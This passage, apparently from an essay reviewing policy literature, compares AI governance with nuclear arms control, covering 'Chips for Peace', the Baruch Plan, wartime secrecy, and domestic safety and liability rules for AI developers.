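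Controlling physical inputs, as nuclear arms control does, can still partly work for AI. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", combines domestic rules for frontier AI, sharing of the benefits, and limits on chip sales to countries that don't join. Dodge and Hochberg object that technology and trained people from Atoms for Peace sometimes ended up in weapons projects. Renting out AI would give away less than exporting reactors did, so long as the supplier kept the model weights.

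Ideas from nuclear strategy help identify differences as well as similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. The comparison with mutual assured destruction, for example, makes it easier to see that sabotage has to come before the danger is certain, but it doesn't show that sabotage would keep the peace.

Warnings from failed policies apply well to AI because they don't require the technologies to be alike. The Baruch Plan, for example, showed that a rival has reason to reject terms that keep it behind, and AI's many uses strengthen that reason. Hatz also cites Toby Ord's study of wartime secrecy, which found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that a leader shouldn't postpone safety work until just before it builds powerful AI, because rivals would probably be close behind and leave it little time.

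The objections apply least to domestic safety rules, which need no agreement with China and don't depend on its honesty. Nuclear regulators require a plant's operator to show that the plant's risks are below a set level, and some of the works Hatz reviews propose requiring the same of AI developers. Others suggest rules on liability and accident reporting. Critics can still argue that such rules slow American companies.

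Governments sometimes consider ideas that would normally seem absurd. Between 1944 and 1951, influential Americans seriously discussed handing their country's atomic monopoly to an international body. MIRI similarly hopes that a crisis could make its treaty possible. The precedent is a reason to have a draft ready, but the American proposal failed even though the world had already seen what the bomb could do at Hiroshima.
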